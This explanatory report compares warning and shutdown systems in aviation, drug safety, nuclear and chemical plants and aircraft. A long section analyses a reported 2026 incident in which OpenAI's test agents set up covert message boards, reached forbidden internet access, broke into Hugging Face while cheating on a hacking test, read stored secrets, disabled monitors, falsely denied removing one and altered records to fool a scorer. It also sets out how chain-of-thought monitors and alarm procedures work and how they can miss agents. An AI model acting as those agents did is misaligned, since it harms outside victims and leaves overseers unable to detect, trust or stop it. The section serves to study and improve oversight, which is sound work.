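The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They had learned not to manoeuvre in response to one, and they were busy preparing to land. They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alarms near airports. Homendy reports that investigators simulated the flight with a newer version of the equipment. Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Suppressing false alarms is often sensible, but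 here it also removed the one warning that the pilots would probably have acted on.

The airport tower had its own alert, which looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. In the half hour before the accident, it was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The controller, who was handling 12 aircraft, responded about 6 seconds after the final alert began. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button, which blocked most of that instruction.

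The rules called for a standard safety alert that gave the other aircraft's position and told the pilots what to do. The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have let either crew avoid the collision. The helicopter crew again said they had an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, but they showed no awareness of the coming collision. The jet's crew saw the helicopter only about a second before impact.

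There had been warnings for years. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane using the airport. Pilots also filed 85 reports through one reporting programme of close calls with helicopters between February 2020 and October 2024.

Near misses are useful because they are far more common than accidents, so investigators can look for patterns before anyone dies. If 1 in 1,000 encounters within 500 feet ended in a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 348 encounters would be about 29%. Nobody knew the true fraction, but even a rough guess would have justified examining the helicopter routes closely.

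The FAA did not use the radar data to count such encounters until after the accident. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the events as a near collision. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew above the permitted altitude. A helicopter crew might also never learn that they had set off a resolution advisory in an airliner.

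Some of the tower's own controllers had identified the danger before the accident, when it was harder to pick out the important events from a mass of data. After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, they proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. They also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, which the FAA rejected on the grounds that the term applied to movements on the ground. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude along the river's eastern shore could pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching the runway.

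The NTSB's probable cause finding, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, therefore focuses on where the route was placed and the FAA's failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It also cites overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) makes 33 recommendations to the FAA, including an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one.

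### How regulators screen reports of side effects

Regulators rely on doctors, patients and drug companies to report suspected side effects. In the United States, companies must send the FDA reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, while doctors report voluntarily. Because these reports are based on suspicion, they don't prove that the drug caused the problem.

These reports cannot show how common a side effect is. Many cases go unreported, and the reports do not include people who took the drug without trouble. Regulators therefore compare reports about one drug with reports about others. Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports on a new drug, of which 20 mention liver failure. It also has 200,000 reports on other drugs, of which 1,000 mention liver failure:

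New drug: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

Other drugs: 1,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.5%

Ratio: 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

At the usual rate, 1,000 reports would include about 5 cases of liver failure, so 20 is worth investigating. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when cases are reported at no less than twice the usual rate, there are at least three of them, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain them. Reviewers then read the individual reports to check whether the problem began after the patient started the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it.

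A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. The ratio may be high because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers are already damaged, or because a news story prompted more reports.

The calculation can also hide a real problem. Suppose the drug also causes nausea, and doctors send in another 3,000 reports about that. The 20 cases of liver failure are now 0.5% of 4,000 reports, so the ratio falls to 1 and the screen no longer flags the drug, even though it is just as dangerous to the liver as before.

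Screening for a drug's side effects works best when the condition it causes is otherwise rare. Thalidomide's effects were noticeable partly because very few babies are otherwise born with malformed limbs. A drug that causes more heart attacks in older people is much harder to detect this way, because so many of them have heart attacks anyway.

### Vioxx, from first signal to withdrawal

Vioxx was a painkiller that the American company Merck sold mainly to people with arthritis. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause bleeding in the stomach, so Merck ran VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients, to find out whether Vioxx was safer.

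The results arrived in March 2000. Patients taking Vioxx had roughly half the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems of those taking naproxen, but they had more heart attacks. In the final count, 20 patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

Merck suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin can. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. There were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference, so naproxen may have given some protection while Vioxx did some harm. The trial gave doctors good reason to worry about Vioxx but did not prove that it was harmful.

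In February 2001, advisers to the FDA recommended changing the label of Vioxx, Merck's painkiller, to tell doctors about heart attacks in patients taking it. The FDA could not order the change at the time, so the new label did not appear until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. Meanwhile, doctors went on prescribing the drug to millions of people.

Stronger evidence came from a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and about 0.8 with the placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the VIGOR results.

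An individual doctor could not easily have noticed this difference, because a doctor with 100 such patients might see only one or two of these events in a year. Among a million patients, however, the same difference would mean about 7,000 extra cases a year. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That range depends on assumptions about doses and patients' underlying risk, but even a much lower figure would mean that the delay harmed many people.

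### What good warning systems share

The resolution advisory is probably the best designed of these warnings. TCAS measures the distance to the other aircraft directly, whereas the light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve. The advisory sounds only when a collision may be seconds away, so pilots hear it far less often than the tower's controllers hear their alert. It gives the crew a specific instruction that they must follow.

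Slower dangers are harder to handle this way, because near misses and side effects build up without any obvious moment to act. An organisation can create such a moment by deciding in advance what evidence will require a response. For example, the FAA could commit to reviewing a helicopter route within 30 days if there were more than three encounters within 500 feet in a month, and to publishing its reasons if it left the route unchanged. In many drug trials, researchers already agree before the trial starts how large a difference in harm would lead the safety board to consider stopping it.

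If the threshold is too low, staff will spend their time on needless reviews and may start treating them as a formality, but if it is too high, the review may come only after an accident. Setting a threshold in advance still makes it harder for an organisation to explain away each new warning.

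## Whether warnings about AI are noticed and acted on

The best-documented test so far of whether warnings about AI are noticed and acted on is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

### Signs in May and an alert in June

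In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models as agents. In many runs it gave them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in this service to ask any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from runs in which OpenAI had blocked it.

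At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in July still did not know about the board or its significance.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity among research systems. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They also found agents using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

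One plausible reason for this advice is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during the test is easy to dismiss, like the nuisance alerts in an airport tower. But OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, and the responders had found them exchanging messages, which nothing in the test required.

### Outage, repair and restart

The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Monitoring systems raised another alert the next day, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

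The responders had repaired a compromised service but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, but the leaders did not know about it. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

The restart was probably the best chance to prevent what followed. A British nuclear operator would have needed approval for a new safety case before restarting, but OpenAI decided on its own to resume two days after the alert, without understanding why the agents had sought control of the service.

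### The break-in and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, which may include impossible tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and about 700 in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

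Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to separate real signals from noise in its security data. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing which model had powered the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the shared service at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

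### Why the early warnings did not work

OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so a lack of warning time was not the main problem. The 27 June alert did not stop the test, the 5 July alert led to a pause of about two days, and only the 19 July alert led to a lasting shutdown. All three came on weekends, when companies often rely on a small on-call team. After its own weekend intrusion, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

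Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team saw the message board in May and another found it in June, but the leaders responding in July did not know about it. Similarly, the Washington controllers' concerns about the helicopter route had led to no change.

OpenAI attributes part of the problem to how it classifies incidents. It says agents can behave in new ways that fit neither its usual safety categories nor its usual security ones. A security team may look for the flaw an intruder used and close it, while a team that studies misalignment would be more likely to ask why the agents were intruding.

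OpenAI also had a better detector that it was not using on these tests. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and OpenAI already had automated monitors that read it. These monitors covered many large training runs and most internal coding work, which OpenAI considered riskier than its tests. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that sentence.

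Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called keeping close track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). His company was the victim, so he had reason to be critical, but OpenAI's own account supports him.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days, but they did not investigate how OpenAI had responded or check its technical report. OpenAI's judgement differs slightly between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying article that they "should have".

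### A pause unless staff can show a false alarm

After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Forlini reports that this was the first time it had paused any part of AI development for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new alarm procedure:

1. Cheap detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step.
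2. When a detector flags something, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
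4. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A pause could therefore come up to an hour after the system first identifies a concern. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI requires the procedure whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in a test or in training by trial and reward.

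The most important change is that the new rule requires on-call staff to have evidence that nothing is wrong before they let a test continue, as a nuclear operator must. In June, they could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule also gives staff a specific action and a deadline, which most of the alarms at Three Mile Island did not.

It is still an alarm rather than an automatic shutdown, because people have to carry out the pause. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases and is building tools to halt whole groups of tests.

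### How many alarms reach a person

The detectors check so many tokens that even a very low error rate would produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, each producing 100,000 tokens, and that 10 of the agents do something dangerous. If the detector wrongly flags one token in a million, it will flag about 9.5% of the harmless agents at least once. Suppose it also catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones:

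Real alarms: 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 9.5% ≈ 950

Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 959 ≈ 1%

Nobody could give each of these alarms a careful half hour, since that would take about 480 hours of work a day. The automated investigators make the procedure practical. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real ones, the number of pages to staff becomes manageable:

Real pages: 9 × 90% ≈ 8

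False pages: 950 × 1% ≈ 10

Share of pages that are real: 8 ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

Clearing the 10 false pages would take up to five hours a day. If staff could clear only half of them in time, they would pause five harmless agents, which would delay some work and waste some computing. That is much less disruptive than evacuating a town, so an AI company can reasonably respond to alarms that are often false.

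But 2 of the 10 dangerous agents would go unnoticed, and a third round of checks would miss still more. This would be serious if one agent could do great harm alone. The odds of detection are better when many agents misbehave together, because catching one can expose the rest. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor with a 1 in 10 chance of catching each agent would miss all 50 about once in 200 attempts.

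This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, as failures of a reactor's backup pumps should be. But copies of the same model may all describe their plans in the same misleading way. Monitors also depend partly on models continuing to reason openly. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found in tests that the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

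### Would the new procedure have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. This is plausible, because hundreds of agents were involved and some wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring. A test on a known incident is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

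More importantly, the real alert of 27 June gave OpenAI much more than a day of warning. An earlier or more accurate alarm would have helped only if staff had responded differently, which the new rule might have made them do. The agents really were doing what the tool had detected, so the June alert was not false. Staff had judged that it did not justify stopping the test, but the new rule does not allow a test to continue for that reason.

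But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. Someone has to decide which alerts those are, and the June alert might not have qualified. OpenAI is writing criteria that will cover unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to get past boundaries. Without clear criteria, staff could avoid the rule by classing an awkward alert as less severe.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July if the alert at 12:03 had been in the top class. The deadline for a pause would then have been 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even 30 minutes may become too long as models get faster, because an agent can do a lot in the time it takes an engineer to wake up and log in.

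### When agents turn off the alarm

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases of agents weakening monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a program's monitor while moving the program to another system, then falsely told the user it had not removed it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

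Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not class these incidents among its most severe. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents pushing too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

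Two cases are not enough to show that models generally try to escape monitoring. Whether an agent turns off monitoring on purpose or by mistake matters less for the reliability of the alarm, because staff are left equally uninformed. The false denial is more worrying, since it means staff cannot rely on the agent to tell them whether the monitor is running.

Engineers would deal with the first problem by making the monitoring fail-safe, like the valve on a gas cooker. A company could require every monitor to send a regular signal, and pause any agent whose monitor stops sending it. This would work only if the agent could not fake the signal.

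METR found that agents had altered the apparent record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, while trying to fool the hacking test's automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is reassuring about those attempts, but it also shows why companies should keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

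### How quickly outsiders find out

Companies that run reactors and aircraft have to tell the authorities about serious events within hours, and often immediately. The newer AI rules mostly allow days:

| Field | Event | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors (US) | Declared emergency | Within 1 hour |
| Reactors (US) | Less serious events, including many unplanned scrams | 4 or 8 hours |
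| Aircraft (US) | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately |
| Medicines (US) | Serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days |
| AI (California) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| AI (EU) | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |

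American nuclear rules require reports of many events that harm nobody, such as an unplanned emergency reactor shutdown. California's AI law, passed in 2025, mainly requires reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue that the events of 27 June did not qualify, so the law might not have led to a report in time to prevent the break-in.

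The EU's code sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told the victim of the Hugging Face intrusion on the same day it connected its agents with the breach, and told the public the next day. But this was 24 days after the June alert. For AI incidents, most of the delay may come before the company realises it has something to report, and a deadline that starts at that point does not shorten that delay.

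Notification was much slower in an Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used those words to describe the disclosure.

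Anthropic had a similar delay with a less serious event. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip could have done more harm if it had named a real person and a detective had believed it.

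In both cases, the outside organisation depended on the AI company to explain what had happened. An airline cannot easily overlook a crash, and investigators can examine the wreckage. When an AI agent enters a website, the only evidence may be a few lines in a log that the website's owner has no particular reason to read. A short reporting deadline is therefore useful only if the company must also monitor its agents and review the records promptly.

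### The records that would settle the question

A few incidents cannot show how often AI companies heed warnings, because outsiders rarely hear about the alarms that staff handled well. A company that wanted to settle the matter could publish, for each month:

- the share of its agents' work that the monitors covered, including tests and other internal use;
- the number of alarms at each level of severity, and how many turned out to be real;
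- the time from the first dangerous action to the alarm, and from the alarm to a pause;
- every case in which staff let an agent continue after a severe alarm, with their reasons;
- dangerous behaviour that the monitors missed and someone discovered later.

Missed cases are the hardest to count because some are never discovered. A company could estimate them by secretly staging dangerous behaviour in a safe environment, as nuclear inspectors stage mock attacks on power plants. If the monitors caught all 300 staged cases, the true miss rate for similar behaviour would probably be below 1%. Some drills should copy the June alert by giving staff a true alarm with an innocent-looking explanation, to test the staff as well as the detectors.

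An outside body would need to check the records, because the company chooses how to classify its own alarms. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. Those investigators would need information about the decisions that METR's first investigation left out, including who received each alert and why they let the test continue.

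Suppose a company's staff received 200 severe alarms in one year and showed within 30 minutes that 140 of them were false. If they paused the AI agents in 58 of the other 60 cases, that would be good evidence that the company acts on its warnings. If they paused the agents in only 20, the problem would be a failure to act on alarms, which better detectors would not solve.

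## How emergency shutdown works in reactors, plants, aircraft and medicines

Acting on a warning often means shutting something down, and the four industries differ in how much a shutdown achieves. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat for months. A chemical plant may still hold tonnes of poison after production ends. Pilots cannot stop an aeroplane in mid-air, and doctors cannot take back a drug a patient has already swallowed.

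### From sensor to control rod

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons. Once enough rods are in the core, too few neutrons remain to keep the chain reaction going. In the most common type of power reactor, electrically powered machinery holds the rods above the core.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how a scram, or emergency shutdown, works in one widely used American design. When a reading such as pressure crosses its limit, a switch sends a signal to two separate sets of logic circuits. Each set opens its own circuit breaker if enough sensors agree. The two breakers are wired in series on the line that powers the control rod machinery, so opening either one cuts the power. The rods then fall into the core, usually within about three seconds.

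In another American design, each rod hangs from a long screw, and nuts grip the screw only while the power is on. When the power goes off, the nuts release the screw and gravity pulls the rod into the core, as Idaho National Laboratory explains. The design is fail-safe, like the valve on a gas cooker, so a broken cable or a blackout has the same effect as a scram signal.

In boiling-water reactors, the rods enter from below, so gravity would pull them out. These reactors instead keep water under pressure to push the rods in. Electricity holds the release valves shut, so a loss of power again leads to a scram.

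### How many sensors have to agree

If any one sensor could shut down a reactor, a faulty one would do so needlessly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* adds that several sensors let staff test the system while the reactor is running. A common compromise is to fit four channels, each a sensor with its own wiring, and let any two of them shut down the reactor. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, includes this "two-out-of-four" logic.

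Suppose each channel misses a real danger 1 time in 100. The system fails only if at least three channels miss it, and there are four ways to pick the three:

4 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 4 in a million

The chance that all four miss it is too small to change this figure. Suppose each channel also gives a false signal on 1 day in 1,000. If one signal were enough to trip the reactor, it would trip needlessly about every eight months. Requiring signals from two channels on the same day would reduce that to about once in 450 years.

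The way engineers combine the sensors matters as much as their number. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes another common arrangement, in which four sensors form two pairs. The reactor trips only if at least one sensor in each pair detects the problem, so the system fails if both sensors in either pair miss it. This happens about 200 times in a million, which makes the arrangement 50 times more likely to fail than two-out-of-four logic, which also uses four sensors.

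All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of channel failures have a cause that disables all four at once, such as a technician setting every sensor to the same wrong limit:

5% × 1/100 = 500 in a million

This shared cause makes the system more than 100 times as likely to fail, and a fifth identical channel would hardly help. It would be better to add a sensor that measures something else, such as pressure rather than water level, and have a different person set it.

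### Two stuck breakers at Salem

On 22 February 1983, the water level fell too low in a steam generator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The sensors and logic worked and sent a trip signal that reached both breakers, but neither opened. An operator who had seen the level dropping tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Three days later both breakers stuck again, and the manual trip came after 25 seconds.

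Each breaker had two devices that could open it, one that acted when it lost power and another that acted when it received power. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that in some plants the automatic signal went only to the first device, while the manual signal went to both. At Salem, poor maintenance had let the latch on the first device wear and jam in both breakers. The device was fail-safe against a loss of power but not against a jammed latch.

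Staff missed the first failure because the manual trip had followed so quickly. They recognised it only on 26 February, when questions from an NRC team led them to re-examine a computer printout. By then they had restarted the reactor with both automatic breakers broken. In its analysis of the two events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the NRC put their combined chance of leading to core damage at about 1 in 200.

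A single breaker had failed twice before at Salem, and according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency had sent plants notices about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough* recounts how reactor makers and electricity companies had fought proposals to protect plants against a failed scram. Their case weakened in June 1980, when dozens of control rods at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama failed to go in fully.

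After Salem, the NRC required plants of this type to send the automatic signal to both devices. According to an NRC memorandum, Salem's owner also proposed testing the first device every 31 days instead of every 62. If a latch is equally likely to jam on any day, it stays jammed for half the testing interval on average before a test reveals it, so the change would cut that time from about a month to about two weeks.

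### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse. Most of the reactor's control rods had graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part reached it.

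This was dangerous only when operators had withdrawn most of the rods, as they had during a test on 26 April 1986. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for a power surge followed three seconds later, according to the timeline published by Nuclear Engineering International. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, so at a steady speed they would have covered a sixth of the distance by then.

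The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by its safety advisers, calls the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The advisers could not say for certain what started the surge, because the pumps were also slowing down, which let more steam form in the core and strengthened the reaction. They thought the answer hardly mattered, because a shutdown system that could have caused the accident was unacceptable whether or not it did.

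Engineers had discovered the problem in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants and said he would correct it, but he changed nothing, and many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Chernobyl operators used the same rods to adjust the power from minute to minute. They had pulled nearly all of them out to keep the reactor running, which left them without a quick way to stop it.

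Operators could bypass some automatic trips by connecting wires to accessible terminals. Soviet experts originally said that one of the bypassed trips would have saved the reactor if operators had left it on. The IAEA's advisers later concluded that it might have destroyed the reactor sooner, because it would have sent the same rods into the core.

### The heat that remains after a scram

A scram stops atoms from splitting in a chain reaction, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and keep giving off heat. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), this is typically about 7% of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, and may fall to 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity, so the remaining heat would be:

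At shutdown: 3,000 × 7% = 210 megawatts

After an hour: 3,000 × 2% = 60 megawatts

After a day: 3,000 × 1% = 30 megawatts

Thirty megawatts of heat can boil away about 13 litres of water a second, or more than 1,100 tonnes a day. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts, as it did at Three Mile Island hours after a successful scram.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Sensors detected the shaking, and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, so emergency diesel generators started to run the cooling systems. The IAEA found that the equipment had responded as its designers intended up to this point.

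About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave 14 to 15 metres high came over sea walls designed for 5.5 metres. The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working and disabled the batteries at three of the six reactors. The plant could in principle cope for eight hours without its main and emergency power supplies, but only if the batteries worked. Fuel melted in all three reactors that had been running, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

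The surviving generator stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two other air-cooled generators failed because their electrical panels were in a basement that flooded, so a few metres of height mattered more than the number of spare generators.

Reactor 1 also had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor condensed in a tank of cold water and ran back by gravity. However, the system's valves were designed to close if control power was lost, to seal the reactor in case a pipe had broken. Japanese government investigators concluded that the flood had probably cut that power and closed them. This safeguard against a broken pipe shut off the cooling that the reactor needed.

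### Separate shutdown systems in chemical plants

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. Plants with serious hazards usually add a separate safety system, with its own sensors, computer and valves, that acts only when a reading reaches a dangerous level. It might then shut off the supply of chemicals, turn off the heating and send excess gas to a flare.

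As with a reactor's backup pumps, the second system adds much protection only if it shares no parts with the first. If both relied on one level gauge, a stuck gauge could make both fail.

Engineers choose each valve's fail-safe position to suit its job. When power fails, a spring usually closes a fuel valve but opens a valve that supplies cooling water. Some chemical reactions produce their own heat, so cutting off the supply of reactants does not stop the reaction already under way in the vessel. Operators may have to add a chemical that halts the reaction or dump the contents into a tank of cold liquid.

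The hazard at Bhopal was stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical the plant used to make pesticides. The plant had stopped producing it several weeks before the disaster, but about 40 tonnes remained in one tank. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into the tank and started a reaction that grew steadily hotter.

Several safeguards should have slowed the reaction or reduced the leak. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the tank cool. The scrubber, meant to neutralise escaping gas, was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare for repairs. Water jets could not reach the height at which the gas escaped. Even in working order, the scrubber and flare were probably too small for such a large release. Refrigeration would have given the staff more time, but the most reliable protection would have been to store much less of the chemical.

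In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to target the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the malware. Staff had treated an earlier unexplained shutdown as an equipment failure. Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' full plan is unclear, but disabling the controllers could have let the plant keep running through a dangerous fault.

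The safety controllers were separate machines from the ordinary controls, but the attackers had reached both through the company's network. Engineers often connect the two so that staff can monitor and maintain them from one place. A plant can reduce this risk by letting data flow out of the safety system but not in, and by requiring staff to turn a physical key before they can change its program.

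### Stopping a fleet instead of a flight

Shutting down an aircraft in flight does not make it safe, so designers concentrate on keeping it flying until it can land. An airliner can fly with one engine out. Many models can also lower a small propeller into the airstream to drive essential systems if all normal electrical power is lost. Regulators limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from a suitable airport, often to three hours' flying time on one engine, so an airliner over an ocean may still be hours from a safe landing.

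Pilots can switch off individual parts, such as an autopilot or a burning engine, but this may create another problem. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings led to two crashes. Government inspectors quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* said that MCAS relied on a single sensor, without the redundancy that would have reduced the risk.

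In the second, the crew used the switches that cut power to the tail's motor, which stopped MCAS. But the tail was already pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel to correct it. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

After a crash like this, regulators can order airlines to stop flying every aircraft of that type. The main events were:

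- **29 October 2018:** a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people.
- **7 November:** the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a faulty sensor could force the aircraft into a dive. The fleet kept flying.
- **10 March 2019:** an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157.
- **11 March:** at 09:00, China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the model by 18:00. Ethiopian Airlines, Cayman Airways and Indonesia also grounded their aircraft.
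- **12 March:** the European Union's regulator grounded the fleet. The FAA said it had no basis for doing so.
- **13 March:** Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States followed later that day.
- **18 November 2020:** the FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service after changes to its design and to pilot training.

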